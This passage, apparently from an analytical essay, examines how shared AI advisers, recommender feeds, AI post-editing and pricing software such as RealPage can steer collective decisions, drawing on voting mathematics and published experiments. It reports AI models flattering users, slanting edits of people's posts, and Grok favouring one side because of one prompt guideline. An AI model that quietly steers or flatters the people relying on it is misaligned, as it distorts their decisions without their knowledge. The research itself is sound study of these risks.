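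Weaker influence reduces the effective number of voters by much less. If 10,000 voters each follow the adviser with probability 0.02, the correlation between any two votes is 0.0004, and the group counts as about 2,000 independent voters. That is plenty for most purposes, but the effective number describes how reliable the group is on average when the adviser is trying to be right like everyone else. It does not measure how much power the group has given to someone who controls the adviser and wants a particular result.

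### A small push on an evenly divided vote

Suppose 10,000 people vote independently between A and B, and each is equally likely to choose either. A gets 5,000 votes on average, with a standard deviation of √10,000/2, or 50 votes. Now an adviser recommends A to everyone, and each voter follows the advice with probability 0.02. The chance that a given voter chooses A rises to 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.51. A's average rises to 5,100 votes, two standard deviations above a tie.

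In general, a nudge that raises each voter's probability by δ adds *n*δ votes. Dividing this by the standard deviation, √*n*/2, gives 2δ√*n*, so A wins with a probability of about

Φ(2δ√n)

Here Φ(*z*) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls less than *z* standard deviations above its mean. With 10,000 voters and a δ of 0.01, Φ(2) is about 98%. The same nudge has very different effects in groups of different sizes:

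| Voters | Expected extra votes for A | Standard deviation of A's vote | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 16 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 500 | Almost 100% |

Random variation in the vote share shrinks as the group grows, but the adviser's nudge stays at one percentage point. Adding voters therefore protects the result from voters' independent mistakes but makes the result easier for the adviser to determine. Condorcet's theorem describes the same effect, with "correct" in place of "recommended". In the 10,000-voter case, the adviser's recommendation wins 98% of the time even though any given voter ignores it 98% of the time, so the freedom to refuse does little to protect the outcome.

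A single official with the same slight tendency to follow the adviser would choose A only 51% of the time. One decider is therefore harder to steer than many when the influence is weak, but easier when it is strong. Somebody who completely deceives or bribes the official gets A every time, while doing the same to a majority of 10,000 voters would be very difficult. Which arrangement is safer depends partly on whether thousands of people already listen to the same adviser.

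The result also depends heavily on the even split. If each voter starts with a 45% chance of choosing A, A would get about 4,500 votes on average, ten standard deviations short of a tie. The same one-point nudge leaves A eight standard deviations short, with a chance of winning still below one in a trillion. The race would become even if each voter followed the adviser about 9% of the time.

Karge gives a general form of this threshold. Let Δp be the margin by which the average voter is more likely to pick the right option than any wrong one. A large enough group will almost certainly choose correctly, even if the leader is always wrong, as long as π is below Δp/(1 + Δp). When voters are right 55% of the time, Δp is 0.1 and the threshold is about 9%; when they are right 51% of the time, the threshold is about 2%. This counts in favour of the premise, since a crowd with a clear and well-founded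 view can withstand a fair amount of bad advice, though very little if it is closely divided.

The calculation makes the adviser look more powerful than it would be in most real votes, because it assumes that nothing else moves the voters together. News, the economy and the weather do so all the time. If such things typically shift everybody's support for A by three percentage points in one direction or the other, the nudge raises A's chance of winning from 50% to about 63%, not 98%. The rule for combining choices matters too. A majority vote can turn a one-point shift into a complete victory, but when choices simply add up, as the farmers' sowings do, a one-point shift remains a one-point shift. (Markets combine beliefs through prices, which is different again.)

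Competition between advisers could weaken the nudge further if their mistakes are independent. Suppose ten advisers have 1,000 voters each, and each adviser independently picks A or B at random to recommend. The typical net effect is about 32 votes in 10,000, compared with 100 for a single adviser, and is smaller than the random variation of 50 votes. But if all ten advisers run on the same model, or on models that fail in the same cases, they will push in the same direction when they are wrong. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture.

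### How alike AI models are

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

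With other features held equal, coming from the same company raised models' agreement in their errors by only about two percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and seven on the larger. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that pattern has continued, today's models may make more similar errors than the ones in the study, but the data are too old to show whether they do.

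Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, and good judges would all have turned them down too. Still, applying to 20 firms protects an applicant from a model's mistake much less than it would if the models' errors were independent.

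How much of this agreement is excessive depends on the baseline. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same leaderboards. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.) Two students who have never met will both pass the easy questions in an exam and fail the hard ones, so their results will look related. Jo and colleagues therefore estimated each question's difficulty and measured how much the models agreed beyond what difficulty would predict. On the smaller leaderboard, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less than predicted. On the larger one, some excess remained, and it seemed to depend on who had built the models.

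But Jo and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell whether the models on the smaller leaderboard are independent or too similar for the method to work. They judged a question's difficulty only by how many models got it wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the analysis will classify the questions in it as hard and find nothing unusual. OpenAI's models appeared almost unrelated when analysed on their own, and their similarity emerged only when the researchers added models from other companies for comparison. The researchers also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can make any pattern of answers look independent.

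The choice of baseline matters less for a crowd's reliability than this dispute suggests. If every adviser fails on the same questions, the majority fails too, whether because the questions are hard or because the advisers are similar. The baseline does matter for choosing a remedy, because replacing one model with a different one can correct errors specific to one group of models but won't help with a question that nobody can answer.

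One way around the problem is to measure difficulty using people's answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, so their disagreements showed which pairs were difficult. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula above, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above 2.6.

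A majority vote among the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Nine independent models of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained 7% to 14% of the shortfall, depending on how finely Kohli graded it. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong in about one case in eleven. The effective number of independent voters was considerably higher for human annotators, at 5.8.

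That comparison probably favours the people, since Kohli defined the right answer as the one most of them had chosen. A model with a defensible but unusual reading of a sentence counts as wrong, and models that share that reading count as sharing an error. People and models may also find different things difficult. But Kohli found similar effective numbers, between 2.0 and 2.5, on two further sets of sentences and on a test of choosing the better of two responses.

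Forecasting is closer to the decisions people might want advice on. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old) to estimate the probability of 568 events that people had already forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, so by the formula the three count as about 1.2 independent forecasters.

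This correlation is weaker evidence that the models make the same mistakes than it seems. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Both models' errors on a question therefore include the same outcome, which is enough to make them correlated. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and write down unrelated numbers scattered around 50%, typically about 20 points away from it. Both will be too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't. If half the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.86. Spiro contrasts the models' correlation with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the human figures come from earlier research, not from the same 568 questions.

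The models' average errors are better evidence of a shared bias. All three overestimated how often events would happen, by between 7 and 14 percentage points. Relying on any of them would have biased people towards expecting too many events, and switching models would have changed only the size of that bias.

### Whether the likeness reaches people

Similar models endanger a crowd only if they influence what its members decide. Spiro looked for this influence in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. He compared the crowd's last forecast on each question before November with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. Overall, the crowd had moved slightly towards the models' forecasts. But it had also moved towards the eventual outcomes, as one would expect when news arrives, and once he allowed for that, there was no clear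 sign that the models had influenced it.

The study had little chance of detecting an effect. If the true effect were as large as the estimate, a study of this size would detect it only 23% of the time (its statistical power). The second forecast came barely two months after ChatGPT's release, before the models whose influence Spiro looked for existed, so the forecasters could only have consulted a much earlier one. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were far more accurate than those of any of the three models, so they would probably be much less likely than most people to defer to a chatbot.

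Spiro also found that the crowd's errors from before ChatGPT existed resembled the models' errors. Of five subject areas, from economics to technology, the models were most overconfident in roughly the same ones as people had been. This suggests that models learn biases from human writing. If so, an AI adviser would often confirm a mistake its user was already inclined to make. But with only five areas to compare, the resemblance could be due to chance.

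An experiment gives clearer evidence that a chatbot can change how far apart people's decisions are. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, recruited 1,510 people in the United States and gave each of them ten decisions from a set of 30, which included how to invest $1,000, how much money to share with a stranger and how to forecast a company's earnings. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made their final choice, either immediately or after discussing the decision with a chatbot for about three minutes, and each participant made some choices each way.

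The chatbot drew people with opposite leanings closer together, even though it tended to flatter people and agree with them, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's initial leaning. Without the chatbot, the two groups' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart, and talking to it narrowed the gap by 0.22. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that it would widen the gap. A version of the chatbot instructed to make users feel confident in their leaning did not change the gap significantly.

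If the chatbot had simply moved everyone some fraction of the way towards one common answer, that fraction would be about a fifth, ten times the 2% in the voting example. That would make it much harder for people's errors to cancel out. But the researchers favour a more benign explanation: the chatbot may have reminded people of points they had neglected, and people leaning in opposite directions had neglected different ones. Participants also made smaller errors, by 0.12 standard deviations, on questions with a correct answer.

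The two groups moved by almost the same amount in opposite directions, so this result is also not evidence that the chatbot steered people toward one side's view. The narrower gap between the groups doesn't necessarily mean that choices as a whole became less varied. Measuring steering would require giving the chatbot a hidden preference, say for risky investments, and seeing how far the average choice moved. Conlon and Schwardmann did not test this, but their result makes it hard to argue that a short conversation with a chatbot has too little effect to matter.

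### Whether different suppliers restore diversity

When everyone relies on the same AI adviser, using models from different companies helps, but less than one might hope. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 AI judges, some of which were the same model with different instructions, that checked product information for online shops. The correlation between two judges' errors was 0.53 if their models came from the same family and 0.34 if they did not. Most pairs were from different families, so the average correlation was 0.36, which made the 21 judges equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The panel was still more accurate than any of its members.

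The ten AI judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would. Changing the model family, the style of the instructions or the random starting point of training did not eliminate their shared errors. In repeated comparisons of two sets of responses, a statistical test that treated every judge's vote as independent found a significant difference 79% of the time, while a test that accounted for the overlap in their errors found one only 52% of the time. Someone who gets the same answer from ten models is therefore likely to be more confident than they should be.

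It may be possible to choose models more carefully. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used a compression program to compare the writing of 38 models. Such programs save space by finding repeated patterns, so two texts that compress unusually well together share patterns. The researchers subtracted the similarity that came merely from using the same characters equally often, then checked how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated tests.

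They scored this agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. The pairs with the most similar writing patterns averaged 0.167, and the most different pairs averaged 0.086. Pairs whose answers were similar in meaning failed together as often as pairs whose answers were not. A buyer who chose models with different writing patterns might therefore remove about half of the excess agreement, but the researchers have shown only that different patterns are correlated with more independent failures, not that they cause them.

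Shared training data could explain some of what is left. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyzes mathematically what happens when several firms train models on the same data. Some mistakes result from random choices made during training, and retraining with new random choices makes it less likely that every model will get the same case wrong. Other mistakes arise because the data lack the relevant examples, and retraining on the same data cannot correct those.

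Suppose ten banks train models to approve loans, and one creditworthy applicant in a thousand belongs to a group that a model can recognize as creditworthy only if its training data includes an example. A sample of 1,000 past borrowers has a 37% chance of containing nobody from that group. If all ten banks use the same sample, there is a 37% chance that they all turn such applicants away. If each bank has its own sample of 1,000, that chance falls to about one in 22,000.

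The banks would get exactly the same protection by pooling their records into one sample of 10,000, and each bank's own model would also be much better. The result in this example depends on the amount of independent data, and centralizing the data does no harm unless somebody tampers with the pool. All ten models would then learn from the same corrupted records.

Having several suppliers helps protect against a company that deliberately slants its advice, even if the suppliers' models make similar honest mistakes. A rival has no reason to copy the slant, and users who compare the two may notice it. Suppose the 10,000 evenly divided voters are split equally among five suppliers, and one recommends A while the others favour neither side. The slant now adds 20 votes instead of 100, and A's chance of winning falls from 98% to about 66%. With a million voters, however, the same slant adds 2,000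 votes to a total whose standard deviation is only 500, so A wins almost every time.

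## How recommender systems and AI editing shift a population

In theory, a slant that reaches only 200,000 of a million voters can decide an evenly divided vote. Researchers can compare such calculations with what happens to real people, because a few social media companies already advise hundreds of millions of users on what to read.

The advice takes the form of a feed, a stream of posts or videos that a recommender system picks for one user. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe the system on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. When a user opens the app, the system narrows billions of videos down to several million candidates. For each one, it predicts how long the user would watch and whether they would like or share it. It combines these predictions into a weighted score and sends the 10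 to 20 highest-scoring videos to the user's phone. The company chooses the weights to suit its business. If it doubled the weight on sharing, videos that people tend to share would rise in everybody's feed at once, and videos that people watch to the end without sharing would sink.

Feeds are nearly suggestion-only, since nobody has to believe a post, share it or follow the account behind it. A typical user of that platform gets about 400 videos a day and swipes past some 280 of them within five seconds. As in the seed app example, millions of people choose separately, while one company supplies the advice and writes the rules. But unlike a farmer using the seed app, who knows that variety B exists, a reader seldom knows which posts the system ranked too low to show.

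### Switching X's algorithm on

The best evidence that a working feed can steer its users comes from X, formerly Twitter. In 2023 the site let users choose between two feeds. One showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The other, which was the default, used an algorithm to reorder those posts, hide some and add posts from accounts they didn't follow.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited active American users that summer without X's involvement. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about 85% said they had kept to the assigned feed always or most of the time.

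The study was effectively two experiments, because participants started on different feeds. Among the 3,759 (76%) who had been using the algorithm, the researchers compared those who kept it with those who gave it up. Among the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed, they compared those who stayed on it with those who switched to the algorithm.

Switching the algorithm on moved people's views to the right. It made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime (42.5% against 37.8%). They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. An index combining all the questions on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence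 interval 0.04 to 0.21). If views follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

Neither party loyalty nor hostility towards the other party changed. The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, and Democrats barely moved, although the sample was too small to compare these groups reliably.

The researchers collected the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Liberal posts rose by only one point, to 33.0%, so the algorithmic feed had nearly twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones. More than twice as many participants were Democrats as Republicans. The sources of posts changed more. News organizations supplied 11.3% of posts in the algorithmic feed, down from 26.7% in the chronological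 one, while political activists supplied 27.3%, up from 21.5%. The loss of news may have mattered as much as the extra conservative posts, but the experiment cannot separate their effects because everyone who got the algorithm got both.

### Why switching it off changed nothing

People who stopped using the algorithm did not move back to the left. Their combined index shifted 0.017 standard deviations to the right, which is indistinguishable from zero. This group was three times as large as the other, so a full reversal would very probably have shown up.

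Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the accounts that people choose to follow. Of the participants whose accounts they could examine, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm ended up following at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. After seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed would be nine percentage points higher for people who had used the algorithm than for those who had not, an increase of 60%. Part of the algorithm's influence would therefore remain if someone went back to the chronological feed.

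This complicates the premise that free choice protects people. People chose to follow the activists the algorithm promoted because they liked what they saw, and because of those follows, they would keep seeing the activists' posts after the algorithm was turned off.

Still, no participant had the algorithm switched on and then off again. Those who gained it had deliberately avoided it before, while most of those who lost it had just kept the default. The contrast between the groups remained after adjusting for age, education and other recorded differences, but the groups may have differed in ways nobody measured, such as how much they like to control what they read. The shift could plausibly outlast the algorithm, but the experiment doesn't prove that it would.

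### Facebook, Instagram and hostile posts

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments that moved Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithm to a chronological feed for three months during the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not change significantly.

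*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle et al., 2023) kept the algorithm but changed what it favoured. The experiment followed 23,377 participants from late September to late December 2020. The treatment reduced posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics to about 36% of the feed, compared with about 54% in the control group. None of eight measures of attitudes changed, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims. The study could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, almost exactly the size of the effect on X, so it could have missed a slightly smaller one.

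Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) got a different result with a third approach. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, they wrote a browser extension that rearranged people's feeds on X as they loaded, again without the company's help. A language model scored each political post for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence, and flagged posts that showed at least four. The experiment lasted ten days, and 1,256 people completed it. After three days with no changes, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed for some participants and inserted extra ones for others.

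Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees cooler. The researchers compare these changes to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. However, both confidence intervals come close to zero. The final survey also took place the day after the experiment ended, so it cannot show whether the changes lasted.

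| Experiment | What changed | Length | Views on issues and events | Feelings towards the other party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Algorithm on | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations to the right | No change |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Algorithm off | 7 weeks | No change | No change |
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram | Algorithm off | 3 months | No significant change | No significant change |
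| Nyhan and colleagues, Facebook | A third less from like-minded sources | 3 months | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X | Hostile posts moved down or added | 1 week | Not measured | 2.11 degrees warmer or 2.48 cooler |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Guess and colleagues found no effect when they took the algorithm away from people who already had it, and doing the same on X also had no effect. Giving the algorithm to people who didn't have it did shift opinion on X, but neither Meta experiment tested that change.

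About half the posts in the X experiment were also political, against 6.9% for the median Facebook user, so even a drastic change to a Facebook feed would mostly affect nonpolitical posts. The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues tested echo chambers by showing liberals fewer liberal posts and conservatives fewer conservative ones, so it did not test steering the whole population in one direction.

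The results on party hostility need another explanation, because hostility changed in one X experiment but not in the other. Piccardi and colleagues targeted the kind of post that might cause hostility and cut people's exposure to it by 91%, while X's own algorithm changed the mix of posts much less selectively. People's feelings about a party are also older and firmer than their views on a prosecution that was in the news that month.

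Differences in the year, the platforms' owners and the news could also explain some of the gap. A better test would assign users to a feed when they join, follow them for a year or more, and then switch the algorithm off for half of those who had it. That would show whether the same people move back.

### When an AI edits what people say to one another

A feed selects from what people have written, but AI can also change the writing itself. For more than two years, for example, LinkedIn had a button that offered to improve a user's draft post. The user could reject the suggested version, but if they posted it, readers took the AI's wording for the user's own opinion.

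In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (May 2026), Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues studied how such tools could affect a whole network. They gave nine language models, from five families, human-written arguments and posts on 13 disputed topics. The models had to turn the arguments into posts, or improve the posts, while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. Software then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by how closely it resembled posts that people had labelled.

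Every model shifted opinions in a consistent direction on most topics. For instance, the edits tended to make posts more favourable to gun control and feminism and less favourable to atheism. Models from different companies had largely similar biases, so choosing a different supplier would give limited protection. Google's Gemma 3 favoured both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump in its edits, so part of the effect may be general enthusiasm and not politics.

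A user would notice if the tool turned a post against gun control into one for it, so the main analysis counted only edits that stayed on the writer's side. The measured bias is therefore an estimate of how much bias a user who rejects obvious distortions could miss. The estimate is rough because no real users took part and the scoring software can misread a text.

Asking a model for its opinions is a poor way to find these biases. Models' stated opinions correlated only moderately (0.41) with the direction of their edits. For example, the models spoke well of atheism but made other people's posts about it more negative.

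To work out what happens when the edits spread, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of how people influence each other. Person *i* starts with an innate opinion, xᵢ(0), between 0 and 1. In each round, they mix that opinion with what they read from others:

xᵢ(t+1) = λ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ yⱼ(t)

λ is stubbornness, the weight that people keep on their innate opinion. Wᵢⱼ is how much person *i* listens to person *j*, and yⱼ is *j*'s opinion as it appears after the AI has edited it:

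y = m x + (1 − m) ν

ν is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion that it leaves unchanged, and it pulls every other opinion towards that point. If *m* is 1, it changes nothing, and the smaller *m* is, the harder it pulls.

Suppose the average innate opinion is 0.5, ν is 0.7, *m* is 0.9, λ is 0.1, and everybody gives equal weight to everybody else. Editing the original opinions once would raise their average by 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.02. But people then read the edited posts and adjust their own views, and the AI edits what they write next. After one round the average opinion is

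0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.518

After two rounds it is about 0.533. It stops rising when the next round would leave it unchanged:

x = 0.05 + 0.9 × (0.9x + 0.07), so x = 0.113 / 0.19 ≈ 0.595

The average has moved by about 0.095, nearly five times the one-off bias. In a network like this one, the general rule is

lasting shift = one-off bias × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

The result depends heavily on stubbornness:

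| Stubbornness, λ | One-off bias | Multiplier | Lasting shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 4.7 | 0.095 |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 1.9 | 0.038 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 |

If people keep half the weight on their original view, the network no longer amplifies the bias. Applying the model to a real platform therefore requires knowing how stubborn its users are on the topic, and their stubbornness may differ greatly between abortion and a new tax rule.

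The researchers also simulated the process on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users and their follower links, with 60% of them letting Gemma 3 edit their posts about abortion. In some versions, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. This multiplier can be high even when the lasting shift is small. If *m* in the worked case were 0.99, so that the AI barely changed each post, the multiplier would rise to 8.3, but the lasting shift would fall to 0.017.

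"Lasting" also means only that the shift continues while the AI keeps editing. The model assumes innate opinions never change, so they pull people back once the editing stops. In the worked case, more than half the shift would disappear within seven rounds. The X experiment gives some reason to doubt that real people recover so readily, because they may keep the accounts, friends and habits they acquired in the meantime.

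### One line in a prompt

Tsirtsis and colleagues also examined the "Explain this post" button, which X had already deployed. It uses Grok, the chatbot made by X's sister company xAI, to give the background to another user's post. Using the instructions X had made public, they had Grok explain 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them, five times each. Another AI model classified each of the resulting 1,170 statements by which side it supported.

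When a post favoured abortion rights, 35% of Grok's statements supported the post and 10% opposed it. When a post was against abortion, more than half supported it and 4% opposed it. The researchers then removed four guidelines from Grok's instructions, one at a time. Without the guideline asking for insights "challenging mainstream narratives", neither imbalance was statistically significant.

The guideline does not mention abortion, and whoever wrote it may not have considered the subject. The audit covered only one topic, with posts from 2016, but it shows how little work it takes to bias an adviser that millions of people can consult separately. It also shows the value of publishing the instructions, because outsiders could find the sentence responsible only because they could test them.

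### Ranking that rewards agreement between opponents

Defenders of decentralized systems can reply that these feeds steer people because their owners designed them to hold attention. A different formula could make it harder for any one group to get its way. X already uses such a formula for Community Notes, the short corrections that volunteers write for misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each proposed note, and the formula determines which notes everybody sees.

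Counting votes would let the larger or better-organized side win. The Community Notes formula instead tries to separate how helpful a note is from how much it pleases one side. In its basic form, it predicts the rating that user *u* gives to note *n* as

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ fₙ

Here μ is the average rating and iᵤ is how generous this rater usually is. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a line between opposing viewpoints, so their product is high when the two are on the same side. The software infers these positions from which raters tend to agree with each other, without using labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. The remaining term, iₙ, is the support a note receives regardless of viewpoint, and it generally has to reach 0.40 for the note to appear.

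For example, take two groups of raters, at +1 and −1 on the line, and suppose that μ and iᵤ add up to 0.2. A rating of 1 means "helpful" and 0 means "not helpful". One note pleases all 900 raters at +1 and none of the 100 at −1. Its average rating is 0.9, but the formula explains the ratings with fₙ = 0.5 and iₙ = 0.3, since 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. The note does not appear. Another note gets an average of 0.7 from each group. Its fₙ is 0 and its iₙ is 0.5, so it does appear, despite its lower overall rating. (The real software also penalizes extreme values, which this example leaves out.)

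Adding another 10,000 supporters at +1 would not help the rejected note, because its iₙ would still be 0.3. The seed app's farmers and the voters in an evenly split election lack this kind of protection. The drawback is that most proposed notes never appear, and false posts on the most divisive subjects may go uncorrected because raters don't agree on a note.

The formula protects much less against an influence that reaches both sides. If raters at +1 and −1 all ask the same chatbot whether a note is accurate, and it misleads them all, the software will count their shared mistake as agreement between opponents. In 2025 X also began letting AI programs write notes, with human raters still deciding which ones appear. This keeps writing notes separate from choosing them, but it depends on raters checking the notes with something other than a similar AI.

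Community Notes also doesn't change how the feed is ranked. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, pushing hostile posts down had no significant effect on how long people spent on X or how often they shared posts, which suggests that a company could change the ranking without losing much business, at least in the short run. But the same software made one group warmer towards their opponents and another group cooler, so a platform that adopts a better formula still has to decide who may change it.

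### What separates a shift in opinion from a loss of control

Nobody in these experiments lost control with no clear way to regain it. A population whose views have moved by 0.12 standard deviations can still change its mind and replace its government. The size of a shift doesn't by itself determine whether people have lost control, since they can change their views much more in response to a good argument and remain fully in charge. Small shifts matter most when a decision is close. Several of the shifts on X were larger than the one-point nudge in the voting example, but they were shifts in views rather than votes, and party loyalty did not change.

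The intent behind a shift is harder to establish than its size. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research showing that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing posts before Elon Musk bought the company, so the tilt they measured was not necessarily planned. Pettit's doorkeeper is a problem even without a plan, because the owner could tilt the feed at will. But legal rules often depend on intent. Tsirtsis and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act treats systems as high-risk if their makers intend them to influence elections, and a button for improving posts would not meet that test.

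Users have difficulty detecting steering. In the experiment with hostile posts, 74.2% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. One of the researchers, Chenyan Jia, told Northeastern University's news service, "We didn't remove anything," so participants had no missing posts to notice.

A person's own experience can even mislead them about how a recommender system is changing the variety of what people buy overall. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, simulated an online shop whose customers could follow its recommendations or ignore them. Individual customers came to buy a wider range of things, while purchases across the shop concentrated on fewer products.

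Slant is easier to detect in a more centralized medium. A newspaper editor can slant a front page, but every reader gets the same one, so a rival can publicly criticize it. Detecting slant in personal feeds takes an experiment with thousands of people, which is slow. Gauthier and colleagues' findings about the summer of 2023 appeared in February 2026, and X could have changed its algorithm many times in between.

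Steering may also be hard to undo, even for the company responsible. Luo and colleagues studied a week-long campaign in 2022 by a Chinese video platform to promote clips of celebrities telling people to go to bed. For randomly chosen users, the system added a small bonus to these clips' scores between 1 and 5 a.m., until one had appeared in the user's feed. Late-night use rose by 14.75%, and the effects persisted for weeks after the bonus ended. The researchers think the system had been showing some people less celebrity content than they wanted, then learned this from their response to the clips and kept recommending similar videos.

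The platform had wanted people to sleep more, and it ended the campaign on schedule, but neither stopped the effect. It could presumably have reversed the effect by retraining the system, if it had noticed and cared to. In all these cases, reversing the effect depends on the company. Users can leave, or they can press the company or their government for changes, but they will hear about any campaign for changes partly through the company's feed.

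## How separate deciders come to act together through shared software

A slanted feed works against its users, who would probably object if they could see the slant. But people who share an adviser may also gain from following it together, at the expense of people outside the system. The best-documented example is American rents. The landlords of thousands of apartment buildings take pricing advice from one Texas company, RealPage. They are free to reject every recommendation, but antitrust authorities accused them of behaving more like a single large landlord than like competitors. Algorithmic coordination is when software produces that result without an agreement among the landlords.

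### What RealPage's software did

The most detailed account comes from the Justice Department, which sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large property managers to the case in January 2025. Its amended complaint, published in the Federal Register (2025), gives only the department's side, and RealPage settled before trial.

According to the complaint, RealPage held confidential records on more than 16 million rental units, although landlords used its two main pricing programs, YieldStar and AI Revenue Management, for only about 3 million. Any landlord can look up the rents that rivals advertise, but RealPage's records also covered the rents tenants agreed to pay after discounts, their renewal terms, and how many people had visited or applied.

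Every night, AI Revenue Management forecast how many apartments in a building would fall vacant, how many people would apply for them, and how many leases the building would gain or lose at each possible rent. The next morning, it recommended a rent for each group of similar apartments. Rivals' confidential data tended to push this recommendation up. The software calculated a minimum and a maximum from the rents at comparable buildings, and it would recommend rents above the maximum but never below the minimum. When rivals' rents rose, it recommended an increase even if the building was leasing apartments as planned.

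The property manager could accept the recommendation, keep the previous day's rent or enter a different one. Accepting was easier because a manager could accept every recommendation at once, but had to reject them one by one, with a written business reason for each. RealPage wanted the reason to be a factor that its model could not have included, such as building work nearby. One of its pricing advisers reviewed the rejections, and any dispute went to the manager's boss. One customer complained that it was "almost like we made it hard to do anything but" accept.

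The auto-accept feature could put rent changes through without a manager's decision. By default, it accepted changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week, though landlords could alter these limits or switch the feature off. RealPage trained its advisers to persuade reluctant landlords to turn it on with the limits at zero, so that it would change nothing at first and the only decision left would be how far to raise the limits. A landlord who raised them no longer had a system that only made suggestions, but could return to one by changing a setting.

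The software still influenced prices after a manager rejected its recommendation. Once the manager had set the rent for a floor plan, the software calculated prices for individual apartments and lease lengths. If the landlord used a setting that RealPage strongly recommended, this calculation used the expiration dates of rivals' leases. The Justice Department therefore argued that rivals' data could affect a landlord's rents even if the landlord overrode every recommendation.

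### How often landlords followed the advice

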